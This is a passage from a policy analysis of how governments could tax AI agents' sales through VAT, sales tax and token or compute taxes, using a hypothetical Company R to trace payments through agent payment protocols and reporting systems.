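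A third EU rule, described in Digital Policy Alert's *Council Directive (EU) 2025/516 amending Directive 2006/112/EC*, starts in July 2028 and covers platforms for road passenger transport and stays of up to 30 nights. Member states may delay it until 2030. The rule can add VAT where none was charged before, because many people who let out a flat do so on too small a scale to charge it. An AI assistant that books the flat might have to add the tax.

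It will often be unclear which platform is responsible, since an assistant may book through a travel site that deals with the owner. In April 2026 the Commission's guidance was still a draft, and members of the VAT Expert Group asked for more examples of such chains and a clearer distinction between this rule and the one for undisclosed agents, according to EY (2026).

### American sales tax

Most American states charge a sales tax on purchases by final customers, and all of those states make "marketplace facilitators" collect it for the sellers who use them. In a Bloomberg Government analysis, Aleksandra Bal of Stripe finds that most of these laws cover platforms that provide a place for sellers to offer goods or services and that directly or indirectly collect the customer's payment and pass it to the seller.

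Bal regards control of the payment as the main test. An assistant that shows products from several shops and takes the money would usually meet it, even if its provider calls it a personal assistant and it looks nothing like a shop. Using an outside payment company might not change this, since the provider could still count as facilitating the sale through its contracts. If the assistant only links to the shop's checkout, the shop probably remains responsible for the tax.

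These laws cover more sales than the EU's rule for goods, because they include domestic sellers and goods of any value. They generally apply once the platform passes a threshold in the state, often $100,000 of sales or 200 transactions a year.

While ChatGPT offered its own checkout, OpenAI was still working out how to handle state sales taxes, Gehan reported in *ChatGPT Shopping Could Get Complicated Fast*. OpenAI's terms made merchants responsible for their sales, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI is having trouble with e-commerce basics like sales tax*. Under OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec*, merchants calculated the tax on each order and kept their existing payment processors. This arrangement supported OpenAI's position that the merchants were collecting payment. But a contract can't override a state's definition of a facilitator, and Tech Brew's *Is OpenAI entering its e-commerce era*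 (2026) warned of heavy penalties if OpenAI got the tax wrong.

### Company R's VAT bill

Company R sells 10 million a year to consumers in Country M, where VAT is 20%. It has to register there, add 2 million of VAT to customers' bills and pay it to the government. If nobody runs the company, Country M must first find a person who can register it.

Company R charges no VAT on its 30 million of sales to businesses. The customers report the 6 million of VAT themselves under the reverse charge. Customers who charge VAT on everything they sell deduct the same amount on the same return, so the government collects nothing from them on these purchases.

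The reverse charge matters for customers such as banks, schools and clinics, which often sell services exempt from VAT and so can deduct little or none of the VAT on their purchases. If a tenth of Company R's business sales went to such customers, they would owe 600,000 and Country M's total would rise to 2.6 million. Without the reverse charge, a clinic would pay 20% more for a local firm's bookkeeping than for Company R's, even if both charged the same price before tax. Hebous and colleagues consider these customers the main reason to tax services that businesses import.

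Mistakes therefore cost Country M very different amounts, depending on the customer:

| What goes wrong on 1 million of Company R's sales | VAT that Country M loses |
|---|---|
| Fully taxable businesses forget the reverse charge | 0, since they would have deducted it |
| Consumers pose as businesses | 200,000 |
| Exempt clinics claim to be fully taxable and deduct the VAT | 200,000 |
| Agents report that consumers live in a country with 10% VAT | 200,000, of which the other country wrongly gets half |

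Under the EU's rules, a seller can treat an EU customer as a business if it obtains the customer's VAT number and confirms that it matches the name and address. If the customer gives no number, a seller of digital services may charge VAT even if it suspects that the customer is a business. An agent can easily check every number before a sale, which should reduce how often sellers mistake businesses for consumers. But the check won't detect somebody who uses a real company's details, and a valid number doesn't show how much VAT that company may deduct.

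### Agents that buy from other agents

VAT is supposed to collect the same share of the final price however many businesses take part in a sale. Suppose three companies in Country M, all registered for VAT, each run an agent. Before VAT, the first agent charges a consumer 2.00 for a translation, the second charges the first 1.50 for part of the work, and the third charges the second 1.00 for data. At a 20% rate, the third company pays the government 0.20 after deductions, and the other two pay 0.10 each. The total is 0.40, or 20% of the final price before VAT.

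Registration thresholds can change this result. Many countries let small businesses stay outside the VAT system, where they neither charge VAT nor deduct it. If the company in the middle is one of them and wants to earn the same 0.50, it has to raise its price to 1.70 to cover the VAT on the data. If the last company also keeps its margin, the translation costs 2.20 plus 0.44 of VAT. The government collects 0.64 instead of 0.40 because it taxes the data twice. If the small company is the last in the chain, the government collects only 0.30. Agents could make both results more common by letting many small businesses specialise in one step of a task.

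A threshold that counts transactions works even worse. At a price of $0.002 per request, an agent's operator would reach the American limit of 200 transactions after earning 40 cents.

Tiny payments also complicate invoicing, and businesses normally need an invoice to deduct VAT. At a 20% rate, the VAT on a payment of 0.002 is 0.0004, so a system that rounded each payment to the nearest cent would record no tax. If an agent made 5 million such payments in a month, the missing VAT would be 2,000. Adding up the month's payments before calculating the tax solves this, and many countries already allow one invoice for a month of supplies from the same seller.

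A monthly invoice helps much less if the agent buys once from each of 100,000 sellers. The agent may have only a seller's web address or payment account, but a valid invoice normally needs the seller's name and VAT number. Without a valid invoice, the buyer loses the credit and passes the tax on as a cost.

A marketplace between the agents could fix this by selling in its own name. It would buy from all 100,000 sellers and send the buyer one invoice, though somebody would still have to check which sellers were registered. US sales tax gives no credits, but a business can avoid tax on things it buys to resell by showing a certificate. OpenAI asks its resellers for a signed certificate and an explanation of how they resell its products (*How do I submit a VAT exemption request*). This paperwork is manageable for a yearly contract but impractical for a purchase of a fifth of a cent.

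### The IMF's case for VAT

Hebous and colleagues conclude that, of the taxes they compare, VAT in the customer's country is the most coherent and least distorting way to tax remote services. It treats foreign and domestic sellers alike. Its credits normally prevent tax from building up in business costs, whereas a digital services tax has no credits. It also avoids disputes about permanent establishments and how to divide profit, because it depends only on the sale and the customer.

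Many of the necessary rules already exist. More than 60 countries require foreign sellers to register and collect VAT on digital services or cheap imported goods. Others still tax a service only if the seller performs it inside the country, and Company R's 2 million would escape VAT under such a law. Hebous and colleagues propose changing these laws, simplifying registration and making platforms collect the tax in some cases. They also propose that the country where a hotel is located tax the full price of a stay, even if the tourist books through a foreign platform. The same rule would work for a booking made by an AI agent.

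They estimate how much a fully effective VAT on digital services could raise, as a share of all tax revenue:

| Group of countries | Upper estimate |
|---|---|
| Advanced economies | About 12% |
| Emerging market economies | 3.4% |
| Low-income countries | 7.7% |

These figures are far above what AI agents could add. They include domestic services, which account for a significant share, and VAT that governments already collect. They are calculated as if collection were perfect, people did not change what they buy, and sellers delivered digitally every service they could, including finance and insurance, which many countries exempt from VAT.

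American experience suggests smaller gains. In 2018 the Supreme Court let states require sellers without a physical presence there to collect sales tax. A 2020 study by Agrawal and Fox, which Hebous and colleagues cite, found only modest immediate gains in revenue, because many large online sellers were already collecting it. A country that has never taxed foreign digital services would probably gain more.

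The IMF paper's estimates are still useful for comparing VAT with the alternatives. A digital services tax would raise much less than VAT on these estimates, partly because Hebous and colleagues assume a rate of 5% on only a tenth of other business services. Customs duties on digital products would raise an estimated 0.01% to 0.33% of government revenue. An international agreement not to charge these duties expired in March 2026, but no country had introduced such duties when they wrote in July.

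### Who pays the VAT

VAT taxes consumption rather than profit. If the developer cut its fee from 12 million to 2 million, Company R's profit would rise to 30 million, but Country M would still collect 2 million of VAT. VAT on the model fee doesn't tax the developer's profit either, because Company R can normally deduct that VAT.

If Company R adds the full tax to its prices and keeps its customers, consumers pay 12 million for services that would otherwise cost 10 million, and the company's profit doesn't change. If competition stops it from charging consumers more than 10 million including VAT, about 1.67 million of that goes to the government and Company R bears the whole tax. Usually, consumers and the company will each bear part of it.

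A lower VAT rate on AI services wouldn't necessarily make them cheaper. Hebous and colleagues cite theoretical work by Kind and Koethenbuerger in which lower VAT on digital newspapers leads publishers to raise their prices, because publishers balance revenue from readers against revenue from advertisers. A provider that sells both subscriptions to an AI assistant and advertising on it has to strike a similar balance.

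Country M should collect the 2 million in VAT, as it would on a local firm's sales. But raising VAT would be a poor substitute for taxing Company R's profit, because consumers in Country M would probably pay most of the increase.

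## Tracing transactions through payment and platform records

Company R's VAT return should show 10 million of sales to consumers in Country M. If Company R leaves some out, Country M has to find them in somebody else's records, usually those of a company that handled the payments.

Suppose a consumer in Country M asks her AI agent to get her household accounts done. The agent chooses Company R, which charges 200 plus 40 in VAT.

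### Paying by card

| Step | Record | Who holds it | How Country M can get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| She instructs the agent | Her request and spending limit | The agent's provider | Directly if the provider has a company in Country M, otherwise through another government |
| The agent places the order | Service, price and VAT | Company R | From Company R, or through Country R if it refuses |
| She approves the payment | Approval of the amount and payee | The agent's provider and some of the payment companies | From whichever of them is in Country M |
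| Her bank authorises it | Amount, date, and the seller's name and country | Her bank in Country M | Directly |
| Company R receives the money | Payouts, usually after fees | Its payment processor and bank | Usually through Country R |

The bank's record of the 240 payment is the easiest to get, but it doesn't show the VAT or the type of service. Those details are in the order record, which is held abroad. Most tax treaties let Country M ask Country R for information that is "foreseeably relevant" to its taxes. Country M normally has to name the taxpayer or describe a specific group, and the answer can take months. This works for checking a known seller but is a poor way to find unknown ones.

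The Future of Privacy Forum explains that the provider's log can also record why the agent made a purchase, so the log may fill some of the gaps.

### Paying by stablecoin

A stablecoin is a crypto token that its issuer tries to keep equal in value to a currency such as the dollar. People hold it in wallets, and a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain, records transfers between them. The same purchase then goes like this:

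1. The consumer buys 240 of stablecoins from a crypto exchange in Country M. The exchange checks her identity, and Country M can demand its records.
2. She sends the coins to her agent's wallet. The exchange knows who withdrew them, but may not know whose wallet received them.
3. The agent asks Company R's server for the service. The server replies with a price and a wallet address, and both sides may keep a log.
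4. The agent signs the payment. A facilitator, a company that checks such payments and submits them, sends it to the blockchain, which shows both wallet addresses, the amount and the time.
5. Company R sells the coins through an exchange, which knows its identity, or spends them without using one.

Country M can read the blockchain without asking anybody, but the blockchain doesn't record names, invoices or countries. To use it, Country M's tax authority has to connect a wallet address to a person or company, which exchanges can often do. In 2017 an American court ordered the exchange Coinbase to give the US tax authority records of about 14,000 accounts, although the authority didn't know the owners' names when it asked.

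### What the payment protocols record

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a purchase needs two signed approvals, called mandates. The Checkout Mandate covers what the user is buying and goes to the merchant. The Payment Mandate lists the payee, amount and means of payment, and goes to the payment companies. Both include the same code, calculated from the order, so an investigator can match them.

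If the user is present, she approves the final purchase. If she isn't, she signs limits in advance, such as a maximum price and a list of shops, and the agent signs the purchase itself. The merchant can trust her approval because an outside body has issued her a digital credential or because the merchant trusts the agent's provider. Neither mandate has to include her name or country. The Payment Mandate names the seller but has no field for a tax number. The merchant decides what goes into the order, and a sample order for $199 shoes in AP2's documentation has no tax line.

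Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the shopping agent may be able to produce both the order and payment mandates in a dispute, while the merchant has only the order mandate and the payment companies have only the payment mandate. The protocol sets no rules on how long to keep these records or how to retrieve them. It suggests that an automated way to find an order from its payment would be useful, and this would also help tax inspectors.

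The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* credits to Stripe, OpenAI and Meta, produces a record much closer to an invoice. Stripe's *Build the Agentic Commerce Protocol checkout endpoints*, in a version from early 2026, lists fields for the buyer's name and email, the delivery and billing addresses with their countries, and the tax on each item. But the buyer's details are optional and come through the agent, so they don't prove the buyer's identity, and they don't include a business customer's VAT number.

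Any agent can use an Agentic Commerce Protocol checkout, though a business may refuse particular agents, according to the protocol's website. The protocol's *Delegated Payment Spec* has the agent pass on a single-use payment token. Merchants keep their own payment processors, so a tax inspector can look for the money where a shop's card receipts are normally recorded.

Visa and Mastercard identify the agent more firmly. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* reports that under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, an approved agent signs its requests and the merchant checks the signature against Visa's registry of approved agents. According to Visa, the agent also tells the merchant its intended action and whether the shopper already has an account there, and it can send payment details. Mastercard registers and verifies agents before they may use its network,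 and gives each a unique identity.

Mastercard's Verifiable Intent also records what the shopper authorised. The shopper, merchant, bank and card network can all review this record in a dispute, according to Payments Industry Intelligence's *Mastercard to strengthen trust in agentic commerce*. Country M could therefore ask the shopper's bank for it, even if the merchant and the agent's provider were abroad. The agent's registration is less useful for tax than the bank's identity check, which connects the payment to a particular person, because one registered agent may shop for millions of people.

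Coinbase's x402, which moved to an independent foundation with 40 members in July 2026 (Linux Foundation (2026)), records the least about people. The core x402 specification has fields for the wallet addresses, the amount, the token, the web address of the service and the blockchain transaction, but none for a legal name, a country or tax. Sign-in and signed receipts are optional features, according to Coinbase's *FAQ*. Another optional feature could carry the seller's tax number and the buyer's country, if sellers had a reason to use it.

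| Design | Link to a verified person | Buyer's country | Seller | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Through a digital credential or a trusted agent provider | Not required | Name and identifier | Only if the merchant's order includes it |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | Name and email, unverified | In the addresses, if the agent gives them | The business running the checkout | Yes |
| Visa and Mastercard schemes | A registered agent, and a cardholder whom the bank knows | Usually the card issuer's country | Name and country, as for other card payments | Usually only in the merchant's order |
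| x402 | None by default | No | Wallet and web address | No |

Coinbase's *CDP Facilitator* reports more than 100 million x402 transactions worth $28 million on two blockchains, an average of about 28 cents each. Coinbase screens them for sanctioned and high-risk addresses, but this is not a tax check. Its batch option can settle thousands of payments in one blockchain transaction, so the blockchain may show only their total. The seller or the facilitator then holds the records of individual sales, and anyone can run a facilitator.

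Some sellers accept x402 payments through an ordinary payment company. Stripe, for example, gives sellers a deposit address and records each settled payment in its own system, according to Stripe's *x402*. Country M can then request information from a company that knows who the seller is.

### What governments already receive

Governments don't have to request every record. Several reporting systems send them data automatically, but none was designed for AI agents.

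| System | Who reports | Main threshold | Would it show Country M Company R's sales? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU cross-border payment data | Banks and payment companies | More than 25 payments to a seller in a quarter | Yes, if Country M is in the EU, but without VAT or invoices |
| EU platform reporting | Online platforms | For goods, 30 sales or more than €2,000 a year | No |
| OECD crypto reporting framework | Crypto exchanges and similar companies | None for ordinary exchanges and transfers; $50,000 for certain retail payments | No, though Country R may receive totals |
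| US Form 1099-DA | American crypto brokers | $10,000 a year for many stablecoin sales | No |

The EU payment data are the most useful for VAT. Since 2024, payment companies have reported the seller's identity and each payment's date, amount and country of origin, but not the buyer's name. A country's tax authority can use these reports to add up what a foreign seller received from buyers there. If a marketplace collects the money, however, the data may show the marketplace as the payee instead of the seller.

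Platform reporting would miss Company R even if it sold through a marketplace. The EU rules cover goods, rentals and personal services, and define a personal service as work by one or more *individuals*. A platform would have to report a human bookkeeper but probably not an AI agent that did the same job. The reports also go mainly to the seller's country of residence, and Company R is not resident in Country M.

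The OECD has consulted on its model rules for platforms. The official business lobby opposed a transaction-based threshold that excludes some sellers, according to Law360's *Biz Lobby Urges OECD To Cut Platform Reporting's Threshold*. Counting transactions works as poorly for AI agents here as it does in American sales tax.

The OECD's crypto framework also favours the country of residence. Exchanges in the first countries to adopt it began collecting data in 2026, and those countries are due to share the data in 2027. Country M will learn how much crypto its residents bought, sold and sent to outside wallets, usually as yearly totals, but not that one of them spent 240 on bookkeeping. Some regulated stablecoins count as electronic money, so countries report them under the rules for bank accounts instead.

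Form 1099-DA reports what a broker's customer received for selling digital assets. It can help the United States tax an American's gains, but it doesn't help identify what a merchant sold. Brokers generally don't have to file it for foreign customers such as Company R.

### Where sales disappear from the data

If Company R receives stablecoins in a wallet that it controls itself and pays its developer from the same wallet, no exchange takes part and nobody files a crypto report. The transfers are still public, but Country M will have difficulty connecting the wallet to Company R, especially if the company uses a new address for every customer.

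Decentralised exchanges, which are programs that let people swap tokens directly from their own wallets, create a similar gap. The OECD framework can apply to a person who controls such an exchange, but if nobody controls it, there is nobody to file a report. The United States adopted a rule requiring some companies that provide access to these exchanges to file reports, but Congress repealed it in April 2025.

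Even the EU payment data can miss a sizeable seller. When the seller's payment company is outside the EU, the customers' banks report instead, and each counts only the payments it handles. Suppose 2,000 customers, spread evenly over 100 banks, each make one €500 payment to a foreign agent in a quarter. Each bank handles 20 of these payments, so none has to report, although the seller received €1 million.

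A seller can also use an exchange in a country that doesn't share crypto data, or doesn't share it yet. The United States, for example, has aimed to start sharing in 2029. Country M can still request information under a treaty, but it needs to know which exchange or seller to ask about.

### How to match sales, payments and invoices

An audit of Company R starts with what Country M should expect to find. Payments from there should total 42 million: 30 million from businesses and 12 million, including VAT, from consumers. An inspector could then proceed as follows:

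1. **Find the accounts.** List the bank accounts, payment processors and wallets that Company R has declared, then make test purchases to see where the money really goes.
2. **Add up the payments.** Use the amounts customers paid, before processing fees. Say they come to 45 million, which is 3 million more than expected.
3. **Remove harmless differences.** Refunds explain 500,000, and customers paying in January for December's work explain another 100,000. That leaves 2.4 million.
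4. **Compare both kinds of customer.** Check the 30 million against the purchases that businesses reported under the reverse charge. If these match, the missing 2.4 million probably came from consumers. It would represent sales of 2 million and VAT of 400,000.
5. **Trace a sample in both directions.** Start with 200 payments and look for their orders and invoices, which can reveal sales missing from the books. Then start with 200 finished jobs in the agent's log and look for the payments, which can reveal customers who paid into an undeclared account.
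6. **Ask for an explanation.** Put the differences to Company R before assessing tax, and ask Country R for records that the company won't provide.

With x402, an inspector can get a seller's price and wallet address without making a test purchase, because a server that requires payment replies to an unpaid request with both. The specification also describes a public directory of services that lists the same details. Country M could collect thousands of addresses this way and see which ones receive the most money, although it would still have to find out who owns them and where their customers are.

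The inspector should also check the tax on each item against the tax on the whole order. Stripe's sample order shows no tax on the goods or the delivery, but a tax total of $1. This mismatch is harmless in documentation, but in a real order it could mean that the seller's systems recorded different amounts for the tax collected.

Several other signs justify a closer look:

| Sign | Possible problem | Possible innocent explanation |
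|---|---|---|
| Model fees rise from 12 million to 15 million but sales stay at 40 million | Unreported sales | Higher prices, or more work for each job |
| The log contains more finished jobs than invoices | Sales outside the books | Free trials or repeated work |
| A test payment goes to an undeclared account | A second set of accounts | A payment company collects for the seller |
| Forty small sellers share one wallet | One business has split itself up | They use the same payment service |
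| Refunds go to wallets that never paid | False refunds that hide sales | Customers have changed wallets |

None of these signs proves that income is missing. They are most useful together, especially when they come from companies with no reason to help the seller.

### The Factor-Origin Ledger

A much more ambitious proposal would record which part of a business's income AI produced. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (Syed, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) proposes an "activity passport" for every software agent or robot above a certain size. The passport would record the machine's identifier, legal owner, operating jurisdiction, type of task, use of energy and computing power, output, safety class and underlying model. The owner, not the machine, would owe any tax.

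A Factor-Origin Ledger would then divide the value added by each task among human labour, AI software, robots, data and other capital. The five shares have to add up to 100%. In their invented example, a delivery firm replaces 70 of its 100 workers with AI dispatchers and delivery robots, and its value added is $1 million a month:

| Source of value | Share | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Human labour | 30% | $300,000 |
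| AI software | 25% | $250,000 |
| Robots | 30% | $300,000 |
| Data | 5% | $50,000 |
| Other capital | 10% | $100,000 |

Syed and colleagues add the software and robot shares to get $550,000, subtract $50,000 of running costs and tax the remaining $500,000. The rate starts at 12%, rises because the firm displaced workers, and falls because it retrained some of them and reduced accidents. The final rate is 12.6%, so the firm owes $63,000.

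The proposal's weak point is how it estimates the shares. It would test what happens without the AI, use statistical comparison, or calculate Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages what each contributor adds in every possible order. Suppose a bookkeeper alone produces work worth 40, an agent alone produces 20, and together they produce 100. Removing the agent reduces the value by 60 and removing the bookkeeper reduces it by 80, which adds up to 140, more than the work is worth. The Shapley shares add up to 100. The agent adds 20 if it comes first and 60 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 40, and the bookkeeper's is 60.

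But an auditor can observe only the combined output of 100. What each would have produced alone has to be estimated, and the company has much better information for doing so. If Company R persuaded the auditor that its agent would produce nothing without supervision, the agent's share would fall from 40% to 30%. Company R's value added is 24 million (its sales less the model and servers), so the taxable amount would fall by 2.4 million, and the tax at 12.6% by about 300,000. With five contributors, the full method requires values for 32 combinations for every type of task.

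Syed and colleagues accept that the shares would be approximations where people and AI work closely together, and suggest standard sampling methods and simplified rules to limit the cost. They also expect companies to relabel work that replaces people as work that helps them, or to send false data. Their tamper-resistant logs would help verify that nobody changed a record later, but not that the record was true when it was made. The formula also seems to subtract some costs twice, since value added already excludes bought-in services such as cloud hosting.

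Auditors could check the arithmetic and the payments, but they probably couldn't verify the division itself precisely enough to support a tax bill. Country M doesn't need that division for VAT or ordinary income tax. The passport is more useful because it connects an agent to an owner. But it has only one field for jurisdiction, and Company R's agent runs in Country S, is supervised by managers in Country R and serves customers in Country M.

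### Privacy, cost and the case against registering every agent

AP2 is designed to keep payment companies from seeing what a customer buys. If a tax authority routinely joined the two mandates, it could learn what medicines people take or which political books they read. Country M rarely needs that information. For VAT, it needs the seller, the amount, the tax rate and the customer's country, and it can ask for the full order when it audits a particular sale. Tax authorities already use EU payment data that don't include the buyer's name.

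Reporting also costs money, and the cost is a larger share of a small payment than of a large one. If it cost one cent to report each of the 100 million transactions that Coinbase handled, the total would be $1 million, or 3.6% of the money that changed hands, which is higher than the rate of many digital services taxes. Reporting monthly totals for each seller would cost far less and would usually be enough to decide whom to audit.

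The argument for registering every agent is that an inspector could trace any transaction to a responsible owner. Card networks already register agents, which suggests that registration can work when it gives an agent something it needs, in this case access to payments. A government register would also cover agents that never use a card.

But it is unclear what counts as one agent. If Company R started 1,000 copies a day and each needed a passport, it would file 365,000 registrations a year for a single taxpayer. A hobbyist whose agent sorts her email would also have to register it unless the law exempted small agents. Large operators could then use the exemption by dividing their work among small agents. People won't register agents they want to hide or have abandoned. The register would also be an attractive target for hackers because it would show who uses agents and for what.

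Registering sellers is cheaper and serves most of the same purpose. Company R already has to register for VAT in Country M. Country M could ask it to list on the registration form every bank account, payment processor and wallet through which it receives money from customers there, and could then treat payments into any other account as a reason to investigate.

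## Taxing computing power and AI use instead of agents' income

Following Company R's sales through payment records is slow, and Country M has to repeat it for every seller. A government could instead tax something easier to observe than an agent's profit, such as the electricity that runs the agent or the fee for its model. Ramzanali lists ten taxes on data centres and another ten on AI companies and their products.

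Most proposals tax one of four things. One is the token, the unit of text an AI model processes, often a word or part of a word.

| Tax on | Measure | Who reports it | Which country can collect | How to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Electricity, equipment or receipts | The utility or the operator | The country where the building is | Build or rent elsewhere |
| Chips | Number or price of chips | The seller or importer | The country of sale, import or export | Rent chips in another country |
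| Tokens | Number of tokens, or the price charged for them | The developer or its cloud host | The developer's country or the customer's, depending on the law | Run a model privately, or count tokens differently |
| AI company revenue | Sales of AI products | The developer | The developer's country or the customer's, depending on the law | Sell AI in a bundle with other things |

Data centres are the easiest to measure, because utilities already meter their electricity and water, as Faivre and Cen (2026) point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*. One American bill would charge one cent per kilowatt-hour to data centres with more than 1 megawatt of capacity. Its sponsor expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year, according to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. A centre that drew 10 megawatts all year would owe $876,000.

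However, a meter can't separate the electricity a data centre uses for AI from the electricity it uses for other services. Faivre and Cen ask whether the electricity used to produce ordinary search results is AI-related if those results indirectly produce data for training models. Taxing all the electricity avoids this question, but the tax would then also fall on services such as online banking.

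The revenue also goes to the country where the servers are located. If Company R's servers used 10 million kilowatt-hours a year, a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour would raise 100,000 for Country S and nothing for Country M. Country S might also soon lose the servers, since Faivre and Cen expect such taxes to push some computing abroad.

Chips are also easy to count. *Taxing AI to serve public good* (O'Neil, 2025) considers energy, chips and computing time the most practical things to tax, and cites the 15% fee that the United States charged on sales of certain AI chips to China. A country that exports chips can charge such a fee, but Country M could only tax the chips it imports. This would discourage building data centres there and would miss the servers in Country S.

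Tokens and revenue are more promising for Country M because both can follow the customer.

### A charge per token or a percentage of the price

Kravcenko observes in *As the US debates taxing AI, why should Latvia care?* that "token tax" refers to several different ideas. Tom Steyer, while running for governor of California, proposed a tax of a fraction of a cent on every unit of data that large AI companies process. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) also lists Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as a supporter of a token tax. But according to *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), Amodei suggested a tax of about 3% on revenue from models.

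The two kinds of tax can start out equal but soon diverge. Suppose Company R pays its developer 10 per million tokens, so it gets 1.2 trillion tokens for its 12 million. The price then falls to 2 per million.

| | Tokens used | Model fees | Tax at 5% of the price | Tax at 0.50 per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of 10 | 1.2 trillion | 12 million | 600,000 | 600,000 |
| Price of 2, same use | 1.2 trillion | 2.4 million | 120,000 | 600,000 |
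| Price of 2, five times the use | 6 trillion | 12 million | 600,000 | 3 million |

The percentage tax depends on what Company R spends, and the fixed charge depends on how much it uses. After the price falls, the fixed charge rises from 5% to 25% of the price, so a legislature would have to keep cutting it to stop it from becoming a heavy tax. If AI becomes very cheap and replaces many workers, the percentage tax may raise little money just when the government needs more.

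Developers also count tokens differently. Suppose Company R's developer changes its software so that it splits the same text into 20% fewer tokens, and raises the price of each token by 25%. Company R's bill stays the same, and so does a 5% tax on it, but a fixed charge falls from 600,000 to 480,000. Language is a problem for both taxes. If the same ledger takes twice as many tokens in Country M's language as in English, the fixed charge doubles, and the percentage tax doubles too if the developer bills by the token.

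The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would make large AI companies pay 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is higher. These rates apply while unemployment is 5% or less and increase as unemployment rises above that level, as Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*. A summary by the policy tracker PRIA, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, explains that tokens would be taxed on their fair market value, so neither measure is a fixed charge.

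The bill's main sponsor, Greg Casar, told the New York Times that two measures would prevent companies from gaming the system (TaxProf Blog's *NY Times*). A developer with AI revenue of $100 million would owe $3 million under the revenue measure. The token measure would produce more only if the developer's tokens were worth over $150 million, which could happen if the developer gave away much of its service.

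### Irwin's case for taxing AI where customers are billed

In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) make the fullest case for a token tax. They propose adding a percentage to what a developer charges for tokens and giving the money to the country where the user is billed. At a rate of 10%, a developer would owe 10 cents on a $1 charge.

They argue that this helps countries without a leading developer. Most frontier developers and advanced chips are in a few rich countries, and other countries have to rent access. If a government taxes profit or automation instead, the company can run its models in a low-tax country. A tax based on the customer's location avoids this problem, because a customer in Argentina remains in Argentina wherever the model runs. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, a simulated tax on AI revenue in Britain likewise raises the same amount whether the servers are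 in London or Oregon.

Irwin and colleagues are right about the location of servers, but VAT already has this advantage. On a consumer's subscription to an assistant, Country M's 20% VAT raises four times as much as a 5% token tax would. A country that doesn't yet collect VAT from foreign sellers of digital services would usually gain more by starting to do so than by introducing a token tax.

Their proposal also exempts small AI companies and, to avoid discouraging investment, business use. The business exemption fits badly with their reasons for the tax. They worry about firms replacing workers with AI, and they present the token tax as a kind of robot tax, which is meant to remove the tax advantage of replacing workers. But a firm that replaces its clerks with an agent is a business customer, so it would not pay the tax. Steyer's campaign instead wanted a tax on large-scale corporate use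 that exempted consumers, which would at least affect a firm's decision to replace a worker.

To enforce the tax, Irwin and colleagues would have cloud hosts check developers' token counts from the outside. If that failed, the developer would pay a standard amount based on average use of that type of model. As a last resort, auditors would examine how the model produced its answers. The first two methods are still technically unsolved, so for now the tax would need the audits, which developers would resist because they expose trade secrets.

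Much of this checking seems unnecessary for a tax on the price. The authority mainly needs the developer's bills, which it can compare with payment records. Token counts matter more when there is no ordinary bill, for instance because the service is free or the developer supplies another company in its own group.

Irwin and colleagues also compare tokens with computing power, measured by the number of calculations, as a basis for taxation. If a developer halves the calculations needed to produce 1,000 tokens of website code, a compute tax falls by half even though the code replaces as much human work as before. They conclude that tokens are the steadier measure. But if a better model writes the same website in 500 tokens, a tax at a fixed rate per token also falls by half. They accept that a compute tax may be easier to audit and would consider combining the two.

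The proposal is still at an early stage. In October 2026 Irwin presented a project to model how a token tax would affect the British economy, and its abstract says many technical, economic and legal questions remain unanswered (INET Oxford's *Token taxes as a mechanism for reducing AI-driven power concentration*).

### Who would collect from Company R?

A 5% charge on Company R's 12 million of model fees raises 600,000. Which country gets it depends entirely on the design:

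| Design of the 5% charge | Who collects | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| On everything the developer sells, in its home country | Country D | 600,000 |
| Where the developer's customer is billed | Country R | 600,000 |
| Where the customer is billed, with business use exempt | Nobody | 0 |
| Where the final customer is, including businesses | Country M | 600,000 |
| Where the final customer is, consumers only | Country M | 150,000 |

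Country M is the market for the bookkeeping, but the developer bills Company R in Country R. Irwin's tax would therefore raise nothing for Country M from this business. It would also raise nothing for Country R, because Company R is a business customer.

Country M could base the tax on where the final customer is by requiring Company R to declare its model fees along with its VAT. All of Company R's customers are in Country M, so the whole 12 million would count, or a quarter of it if the tax covered only consumers. A company that sold in ten countries would have to divide its fees among them, and none of the ten could check the total without records from the developer in Country D.

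Country M could raise the same 150,000 more simply by charging Company R's consumers an extra 1.5 percentage points of VAT, using a sales figure it already receives.

### Private models, foreign hosts and bundles

Some developers publish the weights of their models so that anyone can run them. If Company R ran one of these open-weight models itself, it would pay no model fee and no token tax, though it would need more servers.

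A low tax probably wouldn't cause many companies to switch to running their own models. Company R would already have a reason to switch if running its own model added less than 12 million to its other costs, so the 5% tax changes its decision only if the extra cost is between 12 million and 12.6 million. But the tax would not reach companies that run their own models for other reasons, and a higher rate would lead more companies to switch.

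Irwin and colleagues regard privately run models as a core unsolved problem. They suggest researching an international register of advanced chips and hardware features that show how people use the chips. This would be a large system to build for a 5% tax, and it would require cooperation from the countries where the chips are.

For open-weight models, Casar's bill instead taxes the company that deploys the model if it uses the model to reduce its workforce costs, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). An accountancy firm that dismissed 50 clerks would probably have to pay, but Company R could argue that it never had any clerks to dismiss. The rule could therefore favour new companies built around agents over older ones that adopt them.

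A tax on computing power doesn't have this gap, since a private model still needs chips and electricity. But Country S would collect it.

A tax on the customer's bill still applies when the model moves to foreign servers, but it becomes harder to enforce. Irwin and colleagues rely on cloud hosts to check the developers, and Country M can't easily order a host in Country S to keep logs for it. The countries meant to benefit most from the tax also tend to have the fewest hosts under their own laws.

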